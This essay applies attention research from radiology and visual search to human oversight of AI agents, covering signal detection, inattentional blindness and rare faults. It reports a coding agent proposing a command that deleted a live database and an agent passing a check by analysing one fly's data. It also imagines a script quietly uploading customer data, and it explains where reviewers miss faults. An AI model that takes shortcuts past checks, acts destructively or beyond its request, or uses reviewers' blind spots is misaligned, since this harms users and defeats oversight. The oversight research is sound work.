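# Selective attention and what human overseers of AI miss

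## What overseers of AI examine, and how a miss is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. A person who does this is called an overseer, or a reviewer when examining a particular item. Much of the current concern is about agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files, because they can delete or publish something before anyone has read about it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk systems. But overseers can evaluate only what they attend to, and psychologists have spent decades measuring how attention fails in radiology, baggage screening and monitoring work.

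Oversight can fail even when the overseer knows the work well. Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he described setting up a second project on a new laptop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The laptop had no copy of the state file, so Terraform started to create duplicates of everything. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates and leave the live system alone. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer that contained the real state file, and he did not notice when the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then proposed running a single command, `terraform destroy`, instead of deleting things one at a time, and he agreed. That command deletes whatever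 the state file lists, which now included the live website and its database. The database held years of course data, according to Fortune (2026), and the backups were deleted with it. Amazon, the hosting company, took a day to restore a copy.

Grigorev had turned off permission prompts, in which an agent asks a person to approve a single action before running it, so he gave his consent in conversation. He saw the command and knew what it does, but the danger was in a file he was not looking at.

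### Selective attention

Selective attention is the processing of some of the available information at the expense of the rest. Woodman (2026), in *Visual attention*, distinguishes it from alertness, since even a fully alert person takes in only a fraction of what reaches the eye. In everyday speech, "paying attention" mostly means staying alert, and a lapse sounds like a character flaw.

Part of the reason is how the visual system works. A neuron in the visual cortex responds to whatever falls within its own patch of the scene. In experiments with macaques, when two objects fell within one patch, the neuron fired at roughly the average of the rates each object would have produced alone. The rest of the brain cannot work out from that average what is there. When the monkey was searching for one of the two objects, the neuron fired as though that object were alone. Selection therefore makes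 the signal readable by filtering out the other object. It also takes time, and people looking for a target defined by two features, such as a bar that is both red and vertical, take 10 to 50 milliseconds longer for each extra object on the screen.

Effort can redirect attention but cannot make it unlimited. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) reach a similar view in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. They regard the skimming and skipping the developers described as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone could read, rather than laziness.

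*Keeping it real*, a review of visual cognition, argues that laboratory experiments isolate capacity limits that people get around almost effortlessly in natural surroundings. This is a fair objection to relying too much on laboratory work to explain what people miss in kitchens and streets. It probably applies less to a scrolling log of an agent's tool calls, which has little of the familiar layout that helps people know where to look.

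### What there is to look at

What an overseer has to examine depends on when they examine it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, distinguishes three practices: post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. Passi and Singh did fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents carry out ordinary research tasks.

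Post-hoc auditing means reviewing the work after the agent has finished. The output is easy to look at but can mislead. One task in the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used the data from a single fly. By chance that fly was close to the group average, so the final numbers were within the permitted margin and the answer passed. Only checking the procedure exposed the shortcut. An auditor therefore needs the record of what the agent did as well as the result, and records are long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words.

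In real-time monitoring, the overseer looks at commands, intermediate results and changes of plan while the agent is still running, and has to understand them quickly enough to intervene. Permission prompts are one example. The laboratory does not watch its agents live, but Passi and Singh take one of its checks as a model of what a monitor needs. Before trusting an analysis of how flies walk, the lead researcher plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition, and he can see at a glance if they don't. Some errors don't show up in the plot, however. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly shifts every label by one video frame, yet the code runs without an error and the plot still looks right.

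Steering happens before the agent starts, when the overseer examines the instructions, permissions and proposed plan and has to imagine failures that have not yet occurred. At this stage, Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new project separate from the old one, but he overruled it to save money. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers differ widely in how much of this work they do. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings and had barely looked at the alternatives.

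The developers in those interviews mostly examined finished work. Few watched an agent as it ran, and most never opened its reasoning on their own initiative. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result. Developers who leave an agent running for hours have more to read and may divide their attention differently.

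### Three kinds of miss

To say that a reviewer "missed" a fault leaves open what went wrong. Radiologists' errors have a finer classification, which Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody built by recording the eye movements of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. As Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, explain, the recordings separate three cases:

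- In a search error, the eyes never land on the nodule.
- In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that anything caught the reader's interest.
- In a decision error, they stay for a long time or keep coming back, and the reader still does not report it.

According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, Kundel and Nodine counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze came within 2.8 degrees of it, and set the boundary between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds. By these measures, about 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of errors in searches with several targets, argues that a single time cut-off will misclassify some misses because different abnormalities take different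 times to recognise.

All three errors have counterparts in the oversight of agents. In a search error, the overseer never opens the material that contains the fault. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he reads an agent's plan and its final result and does not care what it does in between, so he would miss a substitution like the single fly's. Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` looks like a recognition error, since the command was in front of him and did not strike him as dangerous. His failure to notice the unpacked archive could equally be called a search error, because nobody tracked where he looked. The nearest case to a decision error in the interviews is a developer who stops at code that uses an unfamiliar library, finds it hard to judge, and accepts it because he has no grounds to overrule the model. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not report whether any code accepted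 in this way was faulty, so the case illustrates the pattern but does not prove a miss.

Highlighting a suspicious line may help a reviewer who would have scrolled past it, but does little for one who has already read it and decided it is fine.

Asking reviewers which kind of error they made is unlikely to give a reliable answer. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, long enough for about 12 fixations, and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought they had looked. They were no more accurate than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. Interviews such as those by Dhanorkar and colleagues have the same weakness, so they are good evidence of what developers mean to read but weaker evidence of what they took in.

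### Catch rates, false alarms and the criterion

The classification explains where a miss came from, but not how often misses happen or how reviewers compare. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which cues to a problem have to be available and the overseer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, can be used to measure how often reviewers miss problems and to compare them.

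A reviewer's catch rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. The miss rate is the share that the reviewer doesn't report. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer reports as faulty. It has to be measured alongside the catch rate because a reviewer who reports every item as faulty has a perfect catch rate.

Now suppose that each item leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For harmless items the curve centres on −d′/2, for faulty ones on +d′/2. The distance between the centres, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the reviewer's discriminability: how well he or she can tell faulty items from harmless ones. The reviewer reports an item when suspicion exceeds a cut-off c, the criterion, which expresses how much evidence the reviewer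 demands. It follows that

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If a reviewer with d′ = 2 examines 1,000 actions by an agent and 10 of them contain a fault, the prevalence (the share of examined items that contain a fault) is 1%.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 84% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 2% |
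| Faults caught, out of 10 | about 8 | 5 |
| Harmless actions reported, out of 990 | about 157 | about 23 |

The two bell curves are the same in both columns, so the reviewer tells faulty work from sound work equally well in each. Yet the miss rate rises from 16% to 50% when the reviewer demands stronger evidence. The table also shows why a reviewer might drift toward the stricter standard without losing skill or goodwill. At c = 0 the reviewer stops the work about 165 times, nearly always when there is no fault, while at c = 1 the reviewer stops it 28 times. This is relevant to the low-prevalence effect, the rise in the miss rate when faults become rare.

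The formulas can also be used in reverse, to calculate d′ and c from the catch rate and the false alarm rate. With z as the inverse of Φ, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), and c is minus half the sum of the same two terms. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports results that can be analysed this way. One group of students looked for Waldo in crowded cartoons, and another looked for a letter T among Ls; in both tasks the target was present in one trial out of ten. Without any assistance, the Waldo group caught 65% of targets with 15% false alarms, and the letter group caught 35% with 2%. This gives a d′ of about 1.4 for Waldo and 1.6 for the letters, and a c of 0.3 and 1.2. On this reckoning, the letter group could tell the cases apart slightly better but was much more reluctant to say "present". The tasks differed and these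 are calculations from group averages, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the catch rates alone would have wrongly suggested that the letter group was worse at telling the cases apart.

Signal detection theory reduces everything the reviewer saw to one number, so it cannot distinguish a fault the reviewer never looked at from one the reviewer considered and dismissed. It does show how not looking limits the reviewer. If a fault leaves no trace in the material the reviewer opens, d′ for that fault is zero, and both formulas reduce to Φ(−c). The reviewer can then catch more such faults only by rejecting more of everything. Anyone who checked only the final numbers in the fruit fly task was in that position.

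### From X-rays to logs

Much of the evidence on attention comes from people searching pictures, but overseers of AI mostly read text, code and logs. The mathematics also applies to that material, since nothing in it refers to images, and the capacity limit very likely does too. People also fail to see words they have looked at. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, include a repeated word in a carefully proofread email among their examples, and Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, give a typing error in a CV as an example alongside a tumour in an X-ray.

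The percentages of each type of error differ substantially from task to task, even within radiology, according to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, which surveys scans that consist of many slices. In a simulated flight through the colon, for instance, readers made almost no search errors. The sources disagree about chest scans. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, saw signs that search errors make up a larger share of misses in stacks of slices than in single images. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, found that misses in which the reader never looked at the nodule were rare. It would therefore be unwise to assume that 30% of the faults a code reviewer misses were in lines the reviewer never looked at.

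Reading a log also differs from reading an X-ray, where a nodule has a place in a fixed image. A log arrives in sequence, and whether a line is harmless or disastrous may depend on something forty lines earlier, as it did with `terraform destroy`. However long a reader looks at such a line, he can't judge it without remembering what came before. The 600-millisecond boundary also loses its meaning, because a reader's eyes rest briefly on one word after another whether or not anything is wrong. The closest task in radiology is probably scrolling through a stack of slices. Wolfe suggests that people who do this may overestimate how much they have covered, and readers of long logs could easily do the same.

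Radiologists' expertise may carry over to overseeing AI less readily than their errors do. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists searching for nodules covered on average only 26% of the lung tissue, and that this area contained 75% of the nodules. Radiologists can skip much of the lung because anatomy is stable and they have learned where nodules occur. An AI agent's faults don't occur in such predictable places, and they may occur in different places in a new model.

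Where direct measurements on agents' work exist, they therefore count for more than analogies from the clinic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in which 143 of 1,053 paid testers caught a dangerous command in a permission prompt. Without a false alarm rate for the same testers, though, we cannot tell whether they were unable to distinguish the command from a harmless one or demanded too much evidence before refusing it.

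## Missing what one is not looking for

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to another task, which the person often does well. It differs from the misses that Kundel and Nodine classified, in which readers overlooked what they were searching for.

### From the umbrella to the gorilla

Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen demonstrated the effect in 1975. They used a half-silvered mirror to superimpose a film of a hand-slapping game on one of three people passing a basketball. Twenty-four viewers followed one of the games and easily managed to press a button at every slap or every pass. When the hand-slappers stopped and shook hands, only one viewer mentioned it without prompting. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, report that half of the viewers showed no sign of noticing that or any other odd event in the session.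 In a later film from Neisser's group, a woman carrying an open umbrella walked through a ball game for about four seconds. Only 6 of 28 viewers reported her, though people who watched without a task always did.

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock tested this with a display lasting a fraction of a second. People judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial another shape appeared along with the cross. When the cross was in the centre and the shape a little to one side, about a quarter of people missed the shape. When the positions were swapped, so that the shape appeared exactly where their eyes were pointing, about three quarters missed it, because they had moved their attention to the cross without moving their eyes. Meaning also made a difference. People usually noticed their own name, but not a version of it with one letter changed.

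Neisser's films had a see-through look, and many psychologists suspected that this explained the result. Simons and Chabris therefore filmed some of their scenes normally, with everyone on the floor together. The 192 viewers, nearly all students, counted the passes made by a team in white or a team in black. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla costume crossed the scene for five seconds. Across all versions, 46% of viewers missed her, and in the normally filmed scenes a third missed her. In an extra version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and 6 of 12 viewers missed it.

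When viewers had to keep separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, the share who noticed the intruder fell from 64% to 45%. Viewers' counting errors had little to do with whether they noticed it.

### What people are set to notice

The gorilla was black, and viewers who counted the black team's passes noticed it 58% of the time, against 27% for those who counted the white team's. Which team viewers followed made little difference to whether they noticed the umbrella woman, who wore pale colours unlike either team's. Psychologists use the term "attentional set" for the features or categories, such as the team's colour here, that a person's current task has prepared them to pick out.

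The gorilla resembled the players whom one group was following and the other was trying to ignore, so the film can't show whether people notice an object more because it resembles what they are following, or miss it more because it resembles what they are ignoring. Steven Most and colleagues tested this in 2001 by having viewers track plain shapes of one colour and ignore those of another while an unexpected object drifted across the screen. They found that both influences contributed. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) used a version of this task in which participants counted how often squares of one colour bounced off the walls of a box while a new black or white shape crossed the display for five seconds. The shape was missed by 29% of participants when it had the colour they were tracking and by 87% when it had the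 colour they were ignoring.

Attentional sets also depend on meaning. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, cite experiments in which people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it belonged to the same category as their targets, even when it looked quite different from them.

Knowing about the effect gives limited protection. In 2010 Simons made a second gorilla film for viewers who expected a gorilla. In *But Did You See the Gorilla*, he explains that these viewers concentrated on spotting it and overlooked other unexpected events, such as a change in the colour of the curtain behind the players.

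### Radiologists and the gorilla

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested experts on a task from their own work. They asked 24 radiologists to find lung nodules in five chest CT scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images with about ten nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images close to a real nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it.

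According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. They scrolled past it more than four times on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, and all of them saw it when the experimenters showed them the image again. None of the untrained volunteers who did the same task reported the gorilla.

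For those 12 radiologists, at least, the miss was not a search error. Software that recorded which images they had opened, or even where they had looked, would have listed the gorilla as examined. A tool that counts a line of an agent's log as reviewed because it appeared on someone's screen could be wrong in the same way. Attentional set probably also contributed to the miss, since the gorilla was dark and lung nodules are bright.

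Radiologists do not need to find gorillas, but their training might protect them against missing things that matter to patients. Williams and colleagues tested this with 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training. Each marked lung nodules on a practice scan and then on six more. The last scan, from a real patient, also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, which was visible on 17 of the 66 images. The mass was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66%) did not report the mass when the experimenters asked about it, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes.

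Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan, along with a normal one, to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities on a list were present. The list included lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. One radiologist missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes. So the abnormalities were easy for an expert to see, and the nodule task had kept most of the first group from reporting the larger one. It is less clear which change helped, because the second group had only two scans to read, had no nodules to mark, and saw "breast mass" on the list. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done if asked to report anything abnormal.

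### Who notices

Experts do have some advantage over novices. Four radiologists saw the gorilla, and no untrained volunteer did. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 paper, argues that expertise can also make the effect worse, but it cites a study in which skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the ball game more often than novices. One explanation for the advantage is that the main task takes experts less effort, which leaves them attention to spare. Another is that they have learned to see more.

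Learning to see more does not appear to be the answer, because the radiologists who noticed the breast mass had no more experience than those who missed it. The group ranged from six months to 42 years out of medical school. Those who found the mass were no better at finding nodules either, and specialists in chest imaging had no detectable advantage. The data were too thin to show whether the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week made a difference. Those who reported the mass may have looked at it for longer, but Williams and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to rely on.

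General mental abilities are poor predictors of who will notice an unexpected object. *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* compared whether people noticed such an object with their scores on two tests, one of ignoring known distractors and one of switching attention between a figure and its parts. Neither score predicted noticing, whether the object appeared in a brief display or moved across the screen.

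An organisation therefore has little basis for picking reviewers who are immune to such misses. In the University of Utah's *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*, Williams suggests that understanding the situation behind a miss may matter far more than the experience of the person who made it. Her co-author Drew adds that counting misses is of limited use without asking what the readers were looking for.

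### Blindness, forgetting or reluctance

All these experiments rely on people's own reports. Most researchers have taken a "no" to mean that the person was never aware of the object. In 1999, Wolfe proposed instead that people see it but forget it at once, a view known as inattentional amnesia. A third possibility is that they have some impression of it but hold back from saying so.

The evidence counts against the idea that people see an unexpected object and then forget it. Simons and Chabris describe a study in which Becklen and Daniel Cervone stopped the umbrella film at different moments. When it ran to the end, 35% of viewers reported the woman, and when it stopped just after she left, 33% did. When it stopped with her halfway across the court, still in view, only 7% reported her. If viewers had been forgetting her, shortening the delay should have led more of them to report her. Experimenters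 have also asked people who missed one object to press a key as soon as they saw anything else unexpected. Some still missed a new object as it crossed the screen, more often when its shape, colour and direction were unfamiliar.

Reluctance is harder to rule out, because people asked "Did you notice anything unusual?" must decide how sure to be before answering yes. Nartker and colleagues ran five online experiments with about 25,000 people to measure it. In one, participants judged the arms of a cross while a red line appeared at the left or right edge. Of the 374 people whose answers counted, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it was on. Nearly 64% of the 107 chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. That score would result if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, but Nartker and colleagues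 think it more likely that awareness comes in degrees.

In a much larger repeat of the experiment, people reported how confident they were. Even the 204 who were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing located the line better than chance. But the 601 people one step less confident performed close to chance, which makes the finding for the most confident group less secure.

To measure reluctance directly, Nartker and colleagues asked the same question of people who had been shown no extra object, which gives a false alarm rate. In the largest experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bounces. Noticing something was reported by 71% of those shown the shape and 7% of those not shown it. These rates give a d′ of 2.0 and a criterion of 0.45. A criterion of zero would raise the 71% to 84%, so reluctance accounts for a little under half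 of the misses, but removing it would more than double the false alarms.

People who denied noticing the shape retained little information about it. Their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, which corresponds to about 52% and 55% correct on a two-way choice without bias. They could not say which side it had been on. Effects this small show up only in very large groups, which may be why an earlier test did not detect any. In that test, Neisser and a colleague stopped the umbrella film partway and asked viewers to pick what they had seen from two pictures. After correction for guessing, only 30% had noticed the woman, about the same as in interviews. Nartker and colleagues accept that correct answers could come from unconscious processing, though they consider some degraded awareness more likely.

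For most purposes, an overseer doesn't need to know which account is right. Whether a reviewer never saw an agent's mistake, forgot it, or felt too unsure to mention it, the mistake goes unreported and the agent continues.

The difference matters for designing the questions that reviewers answer. Questions after the fact are useless if nothing registered, but they may recover a weak impression that a reviewer didn't mention. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may keep quiet because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, fear that they couldn't identify it if asked, or worry that mentioning it will make them look as if they neglected the assigned task. A code reviewer could easily have all these worries about a line that seemed slightly odd.

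A form that starts with a general question and gets more specific is probably a poor way to get reviewers to report what they saw. Simons and Chabris asked four questions, the last of which named the gorilla or the umbrella woman. Only one person who said no to the first question said yes to a later one. Nartker and colleagues suspect that people don't like to take back an answer. It would make more sense to ask a specific question before the reviewer has given a verdict, and to word it so that it invites a guess, such as "Did this script contact one outside address or two?"

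Reviewers also have to be given the form with harmless items. Of the 17 radiologists who said yes to breast cancer in the study by Williams and colleagues, two had just said that they noticed no other medically relevant findings. The specific question may have led them to report a mass they had half noticed, or it may have prompted them to agree. We can't tell which, because nobody asked the question about a scan without a mass. One reviewer's guess is also weak evidence, given how close to chance the groups were. It would be most useful as a reason to reopen the log, whereas viewers of the gorilla film could not go back to the film.

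### A reviewer who checks whether the code works

Suppose a company asks an agent for a script that produces a monthly sales report. The script produces a correct report and passes its tests, but it also sends the customer table to an outside analytics service, which nobody requested. A reviewer told to check whether the code works is looking for crashes, wrong totals and failing tests. The upload is a few lines of tidy, working code, so it looks like the other code that the reviewer has good reason to skip over. If attention to code works as it does in these experiments, many reviewers would approve the script even though the upload is plainly visible.

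That inference comes from studies of films, moving shapes and scans, and it may not fully apply to code review. A reviewer has to understand at least some of the code line by line to decide whether it works, whereas someone counting passes can ignore the gorilla. A reviewer might also notice an alarming name in the code, as people noticed their own names in Mack and Rock's displays. But most of the radiologists missed the gorilla in their scans, even though they too could scroll back and forth as they liked and had strong professional reasons to care about a tumour.

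A warning about data transfers would probably help reviewers notice data transfers. It might help much less with a script that quietly widens its own permissions, if reviewers behave like the viewers who were busy watching for a gorilla. Williams suggests that radiologists look over the whole scan before searching for anything specific, and that they use a checklist of findings that people often miss. Both changes could apply to AI oversight, though a checklist only covers faults that somebody has already thought of.

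A direct test would give experienced code reviewers the same working script and randomly assign them different instructions. One group would check whether the script works, another would look for anything the user had not requested, and a third would use a checklist that includes data transfers. Some reviewers in each group would instead get a version without the upload, so that the experimenters could measure the false alarm rate. The experimenters would also have to record whether the relevant lines were on the screen, and preferably where the reviewer looked, to distinguish inattentional blindness from never opening the file.

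In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a medical finding in the wrong place or a line from the television series *Doctor Who*. A code experiment could use the same design to compare a plausible fault with an absurd one. Each reviewer could provide only one real trial, because the first question about an upload would alert them to uploads. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%, the experimenters would need roughly 95 reviewers per instruction to see the version with the upload, plus others to see the clean version.

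## Rare faults and second faults

The radiologists who scrolled past a gorilla were looking for something else. But people also miss things they are looking for and would recognise, and they miss a larger share when those things are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

In 2005, Wolfe and two colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. Kunar (2022) recounts in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People could look at each picture for as long as they liked, so a tool could not disappear while their attention lapsed.

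The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The two groups contained different objects, some of which may have been harder to see, but the gap is very wide. AI agents' faults also come in many kinds, so even if one action in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer may meet a specific fault, such as an unrequested upload, only once in several thousand actions.

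### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

It is hard to test whether professionals make the same errors in their normal work, because nobody knows at the time which patients have a cancer that the radiologist missed. To address this, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer, and 50 came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each went to only one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%.

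| | Clinic (about 1%) | Laboratory (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Cancer-free cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The signs of cancer were therefore visible in the images, at least to some experts.

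The signal detection formulas give a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. The d′ was 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, the laboratory readers would have missed about 17% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 34% of the healthy cases, but they did better on both counts. With 50 cases of each kind, the extra improvement could be chance, or they may have searched more thoroughly.

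The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed they were reading images of real patients. But a false alarm in the laboratory sent no woman for further tests, which might have made readers more willing to raise one. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be very difficult. Radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy cases.

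Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, obtained a different result. They showed lung scans to ten radiologists and ten novices for at most a second each. Bullae, air pockets that are usually harmless, appeared in 40% of the images and cancers in 2%. The radiologists missed 4.3% of the bullae but only 1.5% of the cancers. The novices missed 6.7% of the bullae and 11.5% of the cancers, though their scores varied too much for that difference to be reliable. Knowing which lesions are dangerous may have protected the radiologists against the effect of rarity. But half the images contained a lesion of some kind, so the radiologists never had the long runs of normal images that screening produces.

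### Why people miss what is rare

One explanation is that people learn to give up sooner after many correct answers of "nothing here". A search that finds nothing has no natural end, so the searcher must decide when to stop, a point psychologists call the quitting threshold. Kunar cites eye-tracking work in which people looking for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target at all. In another experiment, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert made prevalence rise and fall in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The abstract, which Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reports that the time people took to answer "absent" followed the wave, but the time they took to find a target did not.

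People who get no feedback on their errors must still decide when to stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, tested whether they rely on how long their successful searches took. To control those times, the researchers used an eye tracker to insert a target near where the person was looking at a chosen moment. The average time to find a target influenced when people gave up on other displays, but the variability of those times did not. Similarly, reviewers who have so far caught only obvious faults near the top of a file may stop reading too early to find the subtle ones.

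The second explanation, a stricter criterion, has the most data behind it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. At low prevalence the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Discriminability differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which is compatible with no difference. The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and the analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

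The direction of this shift is well established, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which Caruso and colleagues think is more likely due to differences between the tasks than to journals publishing mainly striking results. They also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their requirements.

The main new finding is that telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift by about 0.97 standard deviations. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn how rare the targets are. In recent studies of road hazards and of cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only when people received feedback. Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for people who seldom learn whether they were right.

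Reviewers who get no feedback can still miss rare faults, because misses seem to depend on how common people believe the targets to be, and people can learn that in other ways. Reviewers of an agent's work also get lopsided feedback. If they stop a harmless action, the agent's user will probably complain, but an upload they overlooked may never come to light. These studies did not test lopsided feedback, but it seems likely to make reviewers more reluctant to report faults.

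The first two explanations are hard to separate. Someone who stops searching early examines fewer suspicious spots, so they catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. A criterion calculated from those two rates looks stricter even if the person judged each spot by the same standard as before. Wolfe and Van Wert needed response times to conclude that both the standard and the point at which people stop searching change.

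A third possibility is that people see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that option, people missed 10% of tools when 50% of searches contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4%, 10% and 10% respectively. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections. Participants got no feedback, but an on-screen message told them how common tools would be.

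Later experiments showed that hasty key presses explain only some of the misses. Kunar cites several in which people still missed more of the rare targets after the experimenters had removed this kind of error. Fleck and Mitroff themselves point out that their volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Haste is therefore a poor explanation for misses in the mammography clinic, but a better one for misses by someone clicking through a queue of short requests. An "undo" button would help that person only if the action had not yet run or could be reversed.

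The last explanation is that rarity weakens the guidance of attention. A person looking for something keeps a description of it in mind, which draws the eyes toward things that match. When a person has several targets in mind, the descriptions compete, and those of rarer targets may guide the eyes less. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) includes a version of the task in which items appeared in rapid succession, so people could not stop searching early. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), say the low-prevalence effect persisted and take this as evidence of a failure in perception.

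*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes a related test where some targets stood out by colour and others by orientation. The experimenters changed the mix of targets but kept the total number constant. People missed more of whichever type was rarer, so a general loss of alertness cannot be the reason. False alarms did not change, although they should have fallen if people were missing the rarer type because they applied a stricter criterion to it. Finding many formatting errors may therefore do little to keep a reviewer looking for a rare security fault.

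### When a strict criterion is sensible

Demanding more evidence for rare events is often right. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who wonders whether they just saw a flying saucer, and should probably conclude that they didn't. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier worked example, whose d′ is 2, examines 10,000 of an agent's actions, only 10 of which are harmful.

| | Lenient (c = 0) | Strict (c = 1) |
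|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | about 8 | 5 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 9,990 | about 1,585 | about 227 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.5% | 2.2% |

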